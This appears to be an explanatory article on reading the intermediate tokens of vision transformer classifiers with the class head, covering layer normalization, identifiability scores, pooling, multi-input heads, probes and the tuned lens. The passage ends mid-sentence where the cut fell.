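# Reading the intermediate tokens of vision transformer classifiers with the class head

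## How a vision transformer turns image patches into a class label

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors together through a stack of similar layers. The transformer architecture comes from language processing, where the vectors stand for words or pieces of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted it to images with as few changes as possible and trained it to classify them. In a ViT classifier, a final linear layer called the class head gives the image one label. The arithmetic also works if a researcher applies the class head to a vector from a middle layer or to one that stands for a single patch. This procedure, called the class-head readout, gives class scores at every depth and image position, and researchers use it to study how the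 network arrives at a classification.

### From pixels to tokens

In the name ViT-B/16, for example, "B" stands for the Base size, which has 12 blocks and about 86 million parameters, and 16 is the width and height of each patch in pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a trained matrix maps them linearly to a vector of 768 numbers. The two counts match by coincidence, since ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, maps 3,072 colour values to a vector that also has 768 numbers.

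The vector for a patch, here and at every later stage, is called a patch token. At the start it encodes the patch's colours and texture but not its position, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one place in the sequence. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out the position embeddings, ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 64% to 61% in a test with five labelled images per class.

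The model puts one more vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), in front of the 196 patch tokens, making a sequence of 197 tokens. The CLS token's starting value is learned in training and is the same for every picture, so any information it later contains about a particular image must come from the patch tokens. The blocks apply the same weights to the CLS token as to the patch tokens.

These counts are for 224-pixel images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned their models (trained them further on the target task) at 384 pixels by default, which gives ViT-B/16 a grid of 24 by 24 patches.

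### Blocks, updates and the residual stream

Each of the 12 blocks consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small network of two linear layers with a nonlinearity between them). Neither layer replaces the token. Each computes a vector of the same length, an update, and adds it. Writing $x_i^{b}$ for token $i$ after block $b$, the two additions are

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,b} = x_i^{\,b-1} + a_i^{\,b}, \qquad a_i^{\,b} = \mathrm{Attention}^{b}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x^{\,b-1})\big)_i$$

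$$x_i^{\,b} = \tilde{x}_i^{\,b} + m_i^{\,b}, \qquad m_i^{\,b} = \mathrm{MLP}^{b}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{x}_i^{\,b})\big)$$

where $a$ is the attention update, $m$ is the MLP update and LN is layer normalization, defined below. The attention update for one token depends on all 197 tokens, which is why the first line has no index $i$ inside the brackets. The MLP update depends only on the token that receives it.

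An attention layer computes three shorter vectors from each normalized token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of all the values. Each attention layer in ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these computations in parallel, using vectors of 64 numbers, and another matrix maps the joined results back to 768 numbers. These parallel computations are called "attention heads" and are unrelated to the class head. Information passes between tokens only through attention. The MLP layer processes each token separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers, applying the nonlinearity and reducing it back to 768.

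Since every step is an addition, a token at the end of the network is its starting value plus everything that the layers have added to it:

$$x_i^{\,12} = x_i^{\,0} + \sum_{b=1}^{12}\left(a_i^{\,b} + m_i^{\,b}\right)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They were describing language models, but vision transformers have the same structure. In their account, the stream carries what earlier layers have added and does no processing of its own. A contribution persists unless a later layer removes it by adding its opposite.

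Layer normalization puts a token on a standard scale before a layer uses it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the method, which for a token $x$ of $D$ = 768 numbers amounts to

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + h, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}(x_j-\mu)^2}$$

The vectors $g$ (gain) and $h$ (bias) are learned, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Doubling every number in the token doubles both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the token's overall size doesn't affect the result. This matters for reading intermediate tokens, whose size can change as updates accumulate. The mean and standard deviation also come from the one token alone. Batch normalization, the older method, uses averages over many training images, so a final batch normalization would apply the last block's stored averages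 to intermediate tokens. The gain and bias of a ViT's final layer normalization are still fitted to the last block, whatever token a researcher feeds in.

### The class head and its templates

After block 12 the network applies a last layer normalization to the CLS token and hands the result, $y = \mathrm{LN}(x_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{12})$, to the class head. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the head is a matrix of 1,000 rows and 768 columns with one bias per row. Row $w_c$ is the class embedding of class $c$. It gives that class a score, the logit $s_c$, and a softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities:

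$$s_c = w_c \cdot y + d_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{s_k}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A dot product is large when two vectors point in similar directions, so each class embedding works as a template. The more of the pattern $w_{\text{zebra}}$ the normalized token contains, the higher the logit for "zebra". In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) use the term "class prototypes" and assume that each row encodes the pattern whose detection determines the probability of its class.

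The rows are "templates" only in a loose sense, because training adjusts them to tell classes apart, and the zebra row need not otherwise resemble a typical zebra. Adding the same vector to all 1,000 rows would shift all of a token's logits by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged. A logit is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with the other logits of the same token. If one class's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first class is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

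Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer during pre-training on large image collections, then replaced it with a single linear layer for fine-tuning. Here, "class head" means the single linear layer, which is the only one of the two that has one row per class, each as long as a token.

### Why the head fits every intermediate token

An update can only be added to a token of the same length, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept token length constant through all layers. ViT-B/16 produces 13 × 197 = 2,561 tokens per image, counting the input to the first block and the output of each of the 12 blocks. Each token has 768 numbers, the length the class head takes as input.

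Convolutional networks, the earlier standard in image recognition, mostly lack this property. ResNet-50, for example, has 256 channels in its early layers and 2,048 at the end, so its final classifier cannot be applied to an early layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) instead trained linear probes on such networks. They kept the network fixed and fitted a new classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$, to predict the correct labels from the features $h_k$ of layer $k$. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% near the input to 31% at the last layer they tested. A probe measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at a given layer, whereas the class-head readout fits no new weights and measures agreement with the templates the model uses for its output.

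The class head can read intermediate tokens because they have the same width as the final ones, but the result may not be meaningful. For example, each layer of a network could rotate the token arbitrarily, with the next layer compensating for the rotation. The network would classify just as well, but applying the class head to its middle tokens would produce meaningless scores.

### Which token the head receives in training

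The class head commonly takes either the CLS token or the average of all patch tokens after the last block. The averaging is usually called global average pooling. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first found that it performed very poorly, but later traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate for each, the two inputs work about equally well.

Some recent classifiers use both the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) describes a head that takes the two joined end to end. The rows of its weight matrix are twice as long as a token, so applying the head to a single token requires choosing which half of each row to use. SigLIP 2 has no CLS token, so the output of an attention-based pooling layer takes its place.

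The class head's input determines which tokens training pushes towards the class embeddings. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) points out that when the head takes only the CLS token, the patch tokens at the end of the last layer receive no gradient from the training loss, because changing them would not change the output. Patch tokens one layer earlier do receive a gradient, since the CLS token attends to them in the last layer. But this gradient trains them to supply useful information to the CLS token rather than to match a class embedding themselves. With average pooling, every final patch token affects the loss, but only through its share in the average.

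### From language models to image classifiers

The idea of applying the output layer early became known through *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by a writer under the name nostalgebraist. The post describes the "logit lens" for OpenAI's language model GPT-2. GPT-2 multiplies the last layer's vectors by a matrix to score each candidate for the next token, and nostalgebraist multiplied the middle layers' vectors by the same matrix. The version of GPT-2 in the post's main examples has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 text tokens. Predictions from the early layers were sometimes nonsense. In later layers they became plausible, and they often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

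The post also gives a reason why the trick works. A layer that adds to its input can easily leave most of it unchanged, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones, so successive layers tend to keep the same coordinates. This argument suggests a tendency but doesn't prove that the coordinates stay the same, and the post presents the lens as showing only some of the information in the vectors.

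Vilas and colleagues brought the approach to image-classification ViTs, citing language-model studies that had projected hidden states and weights onto the vocabulary. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had shown that it could be used to reverse-engineer these networks. The claim holds for that purpose, but the operation itself was older. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues had already applied the final normalization and the pretrained head to the CLS token of every block in DeiT, a family of ViTs, to craft altered images that would fool other models too. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) then reported applying the class head to individual patch tokens of the last layer, without further training. Vilas and colleagues extended the readout to patch tokens at every depth, and to the updates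 and weights of the layers. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), a later study of how transformers settle their top predictions, adopted their version for the CLS token only, on the grounds that the class head is not applied to any other token during training.

That restriction makes using the lens on a ViT different in kind from using it on GPT-2. GPT-2 predicts a next token at every position of a text, so training fits its output matrix to the last-layer vectors of all positions. A middle-layer vector differs from those vectors only in depth. In a ViT with a CLS token, the CLS token in a middle block also differs from the head's training input only in depth, but Naseer and colleagues warned that the head may still fail to extract all the useful information from it, since the head's weights fit the last block. A patch token in a middle block differs in both depth and kind of token. GPT-2 also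 uses one matrix both to turn text tokens into vectors and to score them at the end, whereas a ViT starts from colour values and ends with class names, so nothing in its design makes a patch token resemble any class embedding when it enters the first block.

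## Reading an intermediate token with the class head

The class-head readout takes only a few operations per token, but researchers do it differently. Some normalize the token first, while others write the formula without that step. They also take different values from the logits. Classifiers whose head expects something other than a single CLS token require further decisions. Any of these choices can change the result for the same token.

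### The procedure

For token $i$ after block $b$ of ViT-B/16, the readout has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and save the token $x_i^{\,b}$.
2. Apply the network's final layer normalization, with its trained gain and bias.
3. Multiply the result by the class head's weight matrix and add the head's biases, which gives 1,000 logits.
4. Use the logits as they are, convert them to probabilities with a softmax, or sort them to find the rank of a class.

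The first three steps amount to

$$s_c(i,b) = w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}_{\text{final}}\big(x_i^{\,b}\big) + d_c$$

One pass through the network produces all 2,561 tokens, so a complete readout of one image contains about 2.6 million logits. For the CLS token after block 12, the formula gives the network's own output, so a quick test of the code is to check that these logits exactly match the model's normal prediction.

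Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* describes the readout as equivalent to deleting every layer between the chosen one and the class head. The article introduces Prisma, an open-source library for studying the internals of vision models. Prisma's "emoji logit lens" applies the head to each patch token and draws the highest-scoring class as an emoji at the patch's position, on a colour scale from blue for a low logit to yellow for a high one. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the final layer's display places cat emojis on the cat and toilet emojis on the toilet. Prisma can also repeat the display for each layer. In one of Joseph's examples, the display shows a cat as a dog just before block 9 and as a cat just before block 10. Joseph presents these as preliminary results on a few images, so they don't establish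 how often the display works.

### With and without the final normalization

*The Explainability Illusion* includes step 2 for every model that has a final normalization. Vilas and colleagues instead write the readout as $E \cdot x$, the class-embedding matrix times the token, with neither normalization nor bias. This may be shorthand, since they write the network's own output the same way, although a standard ViT normalizes the CLS token before the class head. The instructions for their code (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, *Analyzing Vision Transformers in Class Embedding Space*, 2023) give the command that computes the projections but don't mention the normalization.

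To see what the step changes, substitute the definition of layer normalization into the readout:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(g \odot w_c)\cdot(x-\mu) + k_c, \qquad k_c = w_c \cdot h + d_c$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are again the token's mean and standard deviation, and $g$ and $h$ are the trained gain and bias. The first term depends on the token, while the second, $k_c$, is a constant for each class. The unnormalized version, $w_c \cdot x$, differs in several ways.

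The gain changes the template from $w_c$ to $g \odot w_c$. Suppose that the cat template is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the dog template is 1 in the second and 0 elsewhere, and a token has 1.0 and 1.5 in those coordinates. Without the gain, dog has the higher logit. If the trained gains are 2 and 1, the logits become 2.0 for cat and 1.5 for dog. Training fitted the class embeddings to coordinates that the gain had already rescaled, so omitting the gain gives some coordinates too much weight and others too little. Subtracting the mean can also reorder the classes, since the amount it removes from a logit depends on the class embedding.

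Dividing by $\sigma$ sets the balance between the token's content and the constants $k_c$. Suppose the token's part of the formula puts cat ahead of dog by 4 before the division, and the constants put dog ahead by 1. With $\sigma = 2$, cat leads by 2 − 1 = 1. With $\sigma = 8$, cat's lead from the token shrinks to 0.5, so dog leads by 0.5 overall. Without the normalization and the bias, the token's size cannot affect the ranking, but it does affect the probabilities. Doubling a token doubles every difference between its logits, so a lead of 2, or odds of 7.4 to 1, becomes a lead of 4, or odds of 55 to 1. The highest softmax probability for unnormalized tokens can therefore rise with depth merely because the tokens grow.

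The constants can change which class ranks first in a token, but they do not affect comparisons of the same class across patches, because $k_{\text{zebra}}$ is the same in every patch. A map of zebra logits over an image therefore has the same pattern with or without the head's bias, but leaving out the division by $\sigma$ can change the pattern.

### The identifiability score

Vilas and colleagues summarize each readout by the rank of the correct class. They sort the logits from highest to lowest and count from zero, so that the top class has rank 0. For a rank $k$ among $|C|$ classes, the class identifiability score is

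$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

With 1,000 classes, rank 0 gives a score of 1, rank 50 gives 0.95, and rank 999, the last place, gives 0.001. If the order were random, the average rank would be 499.5 and the average score 0.5005. The related identifiability rate is the share of tokens with a score of exactly 1, which would be 0.1% by chance.

The average identifiability score can be high even when the readout puts the correct class first in few images. *Lab Note*, an online research post on CLS tokens, reports both measures for a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet classes. At layer 5, the readout of the CLS token put the correct class first in about 10% of images, while the identifiability score was about 0.95. An average score of 0.95 requires only that the correct class have an average rank of 50, so if its rank is 0 in 10% of images, it can average about 56 in the other 90%.

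A token with only partial information about the class can easily produce this combination. ImageNet includes about 120 breeds of dog. If a token separated dogs from everything else but contained nothing about the breed, the correct breed would land at random among the first 120 places. The token's average score would be about 0.94, but the correct breed would come first less than 1% of the time. The score is high because the token identifies the coarse category, which accuracy doesn't measure.

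The average also does not show how the ranks are spread. If nine images in ten had rank 5 and the tenth had rank 455, the mean score would again be 0.95, the same as if every image had rank 50. The median rank, or the share of images with the correct class in the top five, would distinguish the two cases.

Both measures depend on the number of classes. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection with 100 classes, rank 5 gives a score of 0.95, and the identifiability rate expected by chance rises to 1%. Vilas and colleagues found a rate of 90% in the last block of such a model and 67% in ViT-B/16 with ImageNet classes. Some of that gap may come from having fewer classes in CIFAR-100.

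As a control, Vilas and colleagues ran the same measurements on models with random weights. This matters most for statistics that count an image as a success if any of its tokens succeeds. In the last block of the trained ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first for at least one patch token in 97% of images, more than the 86% that the model classified correctly. But an image has 196 patch tokens, so if each were assigned one of 1,000 classes independently at random, at least one would be correct in about 18% of images. The random model has the same number of tokens, so its result includes this advantage. The trained models scored significantly higher, so the architecture and the scoring procedure can't fully explain their results.

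The control does not rule out all other explanations. For instance, in a misclassified photograph of a dog, the class head's predictions might vary from patch to patch between two similar breeds. A few patches would then be assigned the correct breed without holding reliable evidence for it. The comparison also does not test whether later layers use the information that the class head reads from the patches.

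### Rank, logit, probability and cosine similarity

The choice of score matters because different scores can order the same two tokens differently. Take a classifier with three classes and two patch tokens with these logits:

| | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Piano logit | Zebra's probability | Zebra's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 87% | first |
| Patch 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 24% | second |

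Patch 2 has a higher zebra logit than patch 1, but zebra ranks first only for patch 1. All of patch 2's logits are high, including the one for piano.

A rank compares classes within one token and is unaffected by such shifts. But a class that leads by 0.01 gets the same rank as one that leads by 10, so further evidence for a correct class already in first place doesn't change its rank. A probability reflects the size of the lead, but it changes little near 0 and 1. It also depends on every competing class, so the probability of "zebra" can fall because evidence for "horse" has increased.

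The maps in *The Explainability Illusion* show logits. The paper averages the correct class's logit over the object tokens and over the background tokens, then calculates the alignment fraction A, the share of images in which the object average is higher. A weakness of comparing logits across tokens is that, in principle, two heads with identical probabilities for every input could produce different logit maps. Adding the same vector $q$ to every class embedding leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts all the logits of normalized token $y_i$ by $q \cdot y_i$, which can differ between patches. Subtracting each token's average logit over all classes removes this shift.

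Cosine similarity divides the dot product of token and class embedding by the lengths of both, leaving only the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_c, y) = \frac{w_c \cdot y}{\lVert w_c \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

*The Explainability Illusion* checks whether token length distorts the logit maps. When the logits are negative, a longer token at the same angle has a lower logit, so object tokens could score below the background just because they are longer. In the four classifiers with the lowest A, the object tokens were on average between 0.5% and 7% longer. Replacing logits with cosine similarities changed A by at most 2 percentage points, from 6.4% to 8.4% in the most affected model, so length explains very little of the low A values.

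The effect is probably small because of the final normalization. Before the gain and bias are applied, every normalized token of 768 numbers has the same length, $\sqrt{768}$ or about 27.7, because its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only the gain and bias can make the lengths differ. The check would matter much more without the normalization.

Cosine similarity is less suitable for finding a token's top class. It ignores the head's bias and the length of each class embedding, which both contribute to the model's prediction, so even for the final CLS token, the class with the highest cosine similarity may not be the predicted label. Cosine similarity also still depends on the shared vector $q$, because adding $q$ changes the direction of each class embedding.

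### Average pooling

Logits have a useful property when the head takes the average of the patch tokens: they can be averaged too. If the network normalizes each of the $N$ patch tokens and then averages them, the image's logit is

$$w_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\right) + d_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_c \cdot y_i + d_c\right)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the patch logits, so a map of patch logits divides the prediction exactly among the image positions. The equality does not hold for probabilities or ranks, because softmax and sorting are not linear.

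The most common top class among the patches can therefore differ from the image's label. Suppose one patch has logits of 3, 4 and 0 for zebra, grass and sky, and another has 3, 0 and 4. Zebra is the top class in neither patch, but its average logit of 3 is higher than the average of 2 for both grass and sky. A ViT-B/16 with average pooling gives a rough idea of how much patch and image predictions can differ. Vilas and colleagues found that the correct class ranked first in 52% of its final patch tokens, while the model classified 84% of images correctly.

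Some networks average first and normalize afterwards. *Getting 768 feature embedding from ViT*, a PyTorch forum post, quotes code that makes separate provision for a normalization layer when average pooling is on. If that layer comes after the averaging, the equality fails. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the numbers in patch token $i$ and $\bar\sigma$ that of the averaged token. Applying the same final normalization to each patch token gives patch logits $s_c(i)$, and the image's logit becomes

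$$s_c(\text{image}) = k_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma_i}{\bar\sigma}\,\big(s_c(i)-k_c\big)$$

Each patch now has a weight of $\sigma_i/\bar\sigma$. The normalization in the readout puts all patch tokens on the same scale, but the network averages them at their original sizes, so large tokens have more influence on the prediction than the map shows.

The plain average of the patches' logits can have the opposite sign from the network's own value. For example, if two patches have standard deviations of 1 and 4 and their mean-subtracted vectors are perpendicular, the standard deviation of their average is $\sqrt{1+16}/2$, or about 2.06, which makes the weights 0.49 and 1.94. If the patches' logits for "cat", after subtracting $k_{\text{cat}}$, are 3 and −1, their plain average is +1, but the network's own value is about −0.24. Multiplying each patch's contribution by its weight restores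 an exact division of the image's logit among the patches.

### Heads with more than one input

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels and receive a classifier afterwards. Its official class head takes the CLS token joined to the average of the patch tokens, with one half of each class embedding, $u_c$, for the first and the other, $v_c$, for the second:

$$s_c = u_c \cdot y_{\text{CLS}} + v_c \cdot \bar{y} + d_c$$

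*The Explainability Illusion* scores a patch by replacing the CLS token with the patch's token and leaving the average $\bar y$ unchanged. The patch's logit is then $u_c \cdot y_i + v_c \cdot \bar y + d_c$. Only the first term varies within an image, so the other two cancel in any comparison between object tokens and background tokens. The only part of the head that affects A is therefore $u_c$, the half trained on the CLS token.

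The term $v_c \cdot \bar y$ can change class ranks, however. It adds the same image-wide evidence to every patch, so it could put the correct class first even in patches that contribute nothing themselves. An identifiability rate calculated with this substitution would mix evidence from the patch with evidence from the whole image.

The CLS half might also work differently alone than in combination with the other half. *The Explainability Illusion* checks this by training a new linear head on the CLS token alone for each of eight DINOv2 models, with the network frozen. For each model, it trains for 10 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images) at 13 learning rates and keeps the head with the best validation accuracy. The new heads' accuracy is within one percentage point of the official heads', and A changes by at most 5.1 points, from 75.6% to 70.5% in the largest model without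 register tokens (extra learned tokens that hold no patch).

This is good evidence that A does not depend on the two halves being trained together, but it does not test the patch half. One could also score a patch with $v_c \cdot y_i$, using the weights that training fitted to averaged patch tokens. That is arguably the more natural choice for this model, since those weights determine what the final patch tokens contribute directly to the output. The two readouts of the same patch may disagree.

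Some versions of DeiT have a distillation token, a second learned token trained to imitate another network's predictions. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.heads.deit_head* gives this token its own linear layer and averages its class scores with those from the CLS token, so the model has two embeddings for each class. A researcher can apply either set to an intermediate token, or average the two, but neither set alone reproduces the model's final output. *The Explainability Illusion* avoids this choice by using DeiT models without a distillation token.

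### What 1,000 class names can express

The class head outputs a score for each class in the training labels, whatever its input. ImageNet has no class for "striped", "wheel rim" or "upper left corner". It also has no option for "none of these", so the softmax divides all the probability among the 1,000 classes even for a patch of empty sky. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet has no class for "yellow", "bird" or "animal", and its "wing" class is for aeroplane wings. In one of the article's pictures, the head labels the centre of a green apple as a bagel. "Bagel" may be the closest available label for a round, pale surface, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the network has mistaken the apple for a bagel.

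The logits may still contain information that no class name describes. A token has 768 numbers, and the ImageNet head produces 1,000 logits. If the class embeddings span all 768 dimensions, someone who knew the head's weights could reconstruct the normalized token from its logits. Information about texture and position would be spread over hundreds of logits for classes with unrelated names. A head with 100 classes is more restrictive, because at least 668 of the 768 dimensions have no effect on its logits.

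A linear probe can supply a missing name, but someone must first choose a property and collect labels for it. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the content as a picture instead. Its method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, visualizes what a single attention head or MLP layer contributes directly to the network's final output. The experiments use CLIP ViT-bigG/14, a 48-block vision transformer trained to match images with captions. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 uses this network as its image encoder and can turn the encoder's output back into a picture.

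The method compares a run on the real image with a run on random noise. Let $x$ be an attention head's output in the first run and $x^*$ its output in the second. In the noise run, the researchers replace $x^*$ with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

and set $\alpha$ to 100, which greatly amplifies whatever the real image changed in that head. They also hold the outputs of all later attention heads and MLP layers at their values from the noise run. The amplified contribution can then reach the end only through the residual stream, without other layers reacting to it. The generator turns the result into a picture.

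Takatsuki and colleagues developed this procedure because the earlier, simpler Diffusion Lens had failed for individual layers. Diffusion Lens normalizes an intermediate vector and passes it straight to the generator. It produced pictures from the residual stream that began to resemble the input around block 30, but for single attention heads it mostly produced pictures that resembled one another and were unrelated to the input. The steered version gave recognizable pictures for more heads, including some in earlier blocks.

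To test whether the pictures reflect what the heads do, the researchers superimposed an object, such as a flower, on ImageNet photographs. A vision-language model picked the attention heads whose pictures clearly showed the object. Removing those heads' outputs moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph. The effect was larger than for randomly chosen heads, and nearly as large as for heads chosen by directly measuring the effect of removing them. In a second test, removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the output more, though some of these heads had little effect.

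The experiments used eight images and one encoder. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that the amplification may alter the content and that the generator can add its own details. The method also requires a generator trained to work with the encoder being read, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't have one. The researchers leave visualizing patch tokens to future work, so the method does not yet replace the per-patch readout.

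## The depth at which the CLS token names the class

The CLS token's readout gives one ranking of the classes per block, so it should be possible to find the depth at which the class appears. The answer depends on what counts as appearing. Suppose that for one photograph the correct class has these ranks, counted from zero, after the 12 blocks of a ViT-B/16:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
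|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 430 | 260 | 110 | 40 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The class identifiability score, which rescales the correct class's rank so that first place gives 1, is already 0.96 after block 4. The correct class reaches first place at block 7, loses it at block 8, and holds it from block 9 on. Researchers have used the score, the first block at which the correct class ranks first, and the block from which it stays first, and each measure gives a different depth.

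### Rank improves before accuracy

Vilas and colleagues plotted the average identifiability score against depth for seven ViTs that differ in patch size, number of blocks, training images and the input to the class head. In all seven, the scores of both the CLS token and the patch tokens rose over the blocks, and the patch tokens' scores varied more.

The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so the readout before block 1 always ranks the classes in the same order. With test images spread evenly over the classes, the score and the accuracy therefore start at chance, about 0.5 for the score and 0.1% for the accuracy.

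In *Lab Note*, a researcher's informal, unreviewed post from January 2026, the two measures rise differently from there. For the public model google/vit-base-patch16-224, the score at layer 5 is about 0.95, nine tenths of the way from 0.5 to 1. Accuracy at the same layer is about 10%, only an eighth of the 86% that Vilas and colleagues measured at the output of a ViT-B/16. The CLS token therefore has most of the class information before the halfway point when judged by rank, but little when judged by accuracy.

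Accuracy also rises late in a network whose blocks all have the same weights. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained bViT, a model that applies one block 12 times and then passes the CLS token to a linear classifier. The base-size version reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary ViT-B trained in the same way. When the researchers stopped the model after each step, accuracy stayed low at first and rose sharply after about six steps. They describe no separate classifiers for the earlier steps, so they appear to have used the same class head at every step.

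In an ordinary ViT, the late rise might come from special weights in the last blocks that convert the token into a form the head can read. bViT has no such weights, so a late rise doesn't require them. But its head was trained only on the CLS token after step 12, so the class information at step 5 may have been either missing or present in a form the head couldn't read.

Byra and colleagues also measured how often the CLS token's attention was strongest inside the object, using 12,419 images with object outlines. This rate peaked around the middle steps and then declined while accuracy kept rising. The CLS token thus attends to the object several steps before the classifier can reliably name it.

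### Why new probes do better than the class head

*Lab Note* also trains a separate linear probe on the CLS token of each layer. The probes' accuracy rose gradually with depth and differed substantially from that of the model's own class head. The author concludes that the CLS token represents the label differently at different depths. The probes show that early CLS tokens contain information about the label, but experiments in the same post that shuffle CLS tokens between images suggest that later layers make little use of it.

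Part of the gap may come from a component that all CLS tokens share. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that the first few layers leave the CLS token mostly unchanged, while later layers change it rapidly, mainly through their MLPs. An early CLS token therefore still consists largely of the learned starting vector. Suppose this shared part gives a logit of 5 for "piano" and 1 each for "zebra" and "horse". If a photograph of a zebra or a horse adds 2 to the logit for the correct class, the class head still labels both photographs "piano". A probe can label both correctly by learning a bias that cancels the shared advantage of "piano".

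The class information can also lie in directions that the head uses for something else. Suppose that at block 5 the third coordinate of the token separates zebras from other animals, while the head's zebra template has all its weight on the first coordinate. A probe can use the third coordinate to identify zebras, but the class head may count it as evidence for "piano".

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an extreme case from particle physics. It applies the final normalization and head to intermediate layers of a transformer that separates two kinds of particle jet. It measures the readout with the AUC, the probability that a random jet of one kind scores higher than a random jet of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC rises by 0.862 at the first of the network's two class-attention blocks and by another 0.006 at the second. Since an AUC cannot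 exceed 1, it must have been about 0.13 or lower before the first block. The head was therefore ranking most pairs of jets in the wrong order, which it could do only if the tokens already separated the two kinds. The paper warns that the low early scores do not show that the class information was absent, because training fitted the head only to the output of the class-attention blocks.

In image models, too, the CLS token changes direction late. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each token and its own final state. Patch tokens approached their final direction fairly smoothly, while the CLS token turned most sharply near the end of the network and reached its final direction last. A head fitted to the final direction would probably perform poorly on CLS tokens from earlier blocks.

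A mismatch in direction with the final head explains only part of the late rise. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained new linear probes at each layer on the tokens of the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14. In the middle layers, the CLS token's probe accuracy was below the average for ordinary patch tokens, and it moved ahead only in the final layers. Since each layer had its own probes, the middle-layer result shows that the CLS token had less class information that a linear classifier could read, and a mismatch with the final head cannot explain it.

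Vilas and colleagues trained probes for every layer and token position of ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. In some inner layers, the probes had higher top-1 accuracy than the class head, and probes trained on more images would probably do better still. But the patches with the best probe scores were not reliably the ones the model needed for its classification.

For some images, the class can be read correctly from the CLS token at an earlier layer but not at the last. *Vertical Fusion* (Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate small MLP classifier on the CLS token of each of the 12 layers of a DINOv2 ViT-B. On 50,000 ImageNet images, the last layer's classifier made 10,971 errors, and at least one earlier classifier was right on 18% of them. Nearly all of these corrections came from late layers. The classifier at layer 11 corrected 1,356 errors, the one at layer 9 corrected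 246, and the one at layer 5 corrected 7.

Some of these corrections may be luck, because 11 additional classifiers have 11 more chances to be right about a borderline image. The share of corrected errors was as high as 76% on other datasets, but the datasets with the highest shares have only 2 to 10 classes, and when there are two classes, any classifier that disagrees with a wrong answer is right.

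### The tuned lens

Language-model researchers had already found similar problems with the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the lens's average prediction over many texts with the final layer's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, because the lens systematically favoured some words. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by 0.0068 bits.

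Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_b$ and a vector $t_b$ for each layer and applies them to the token before the usual readout. For the CLS token of a ViT, it would give the class probabilities

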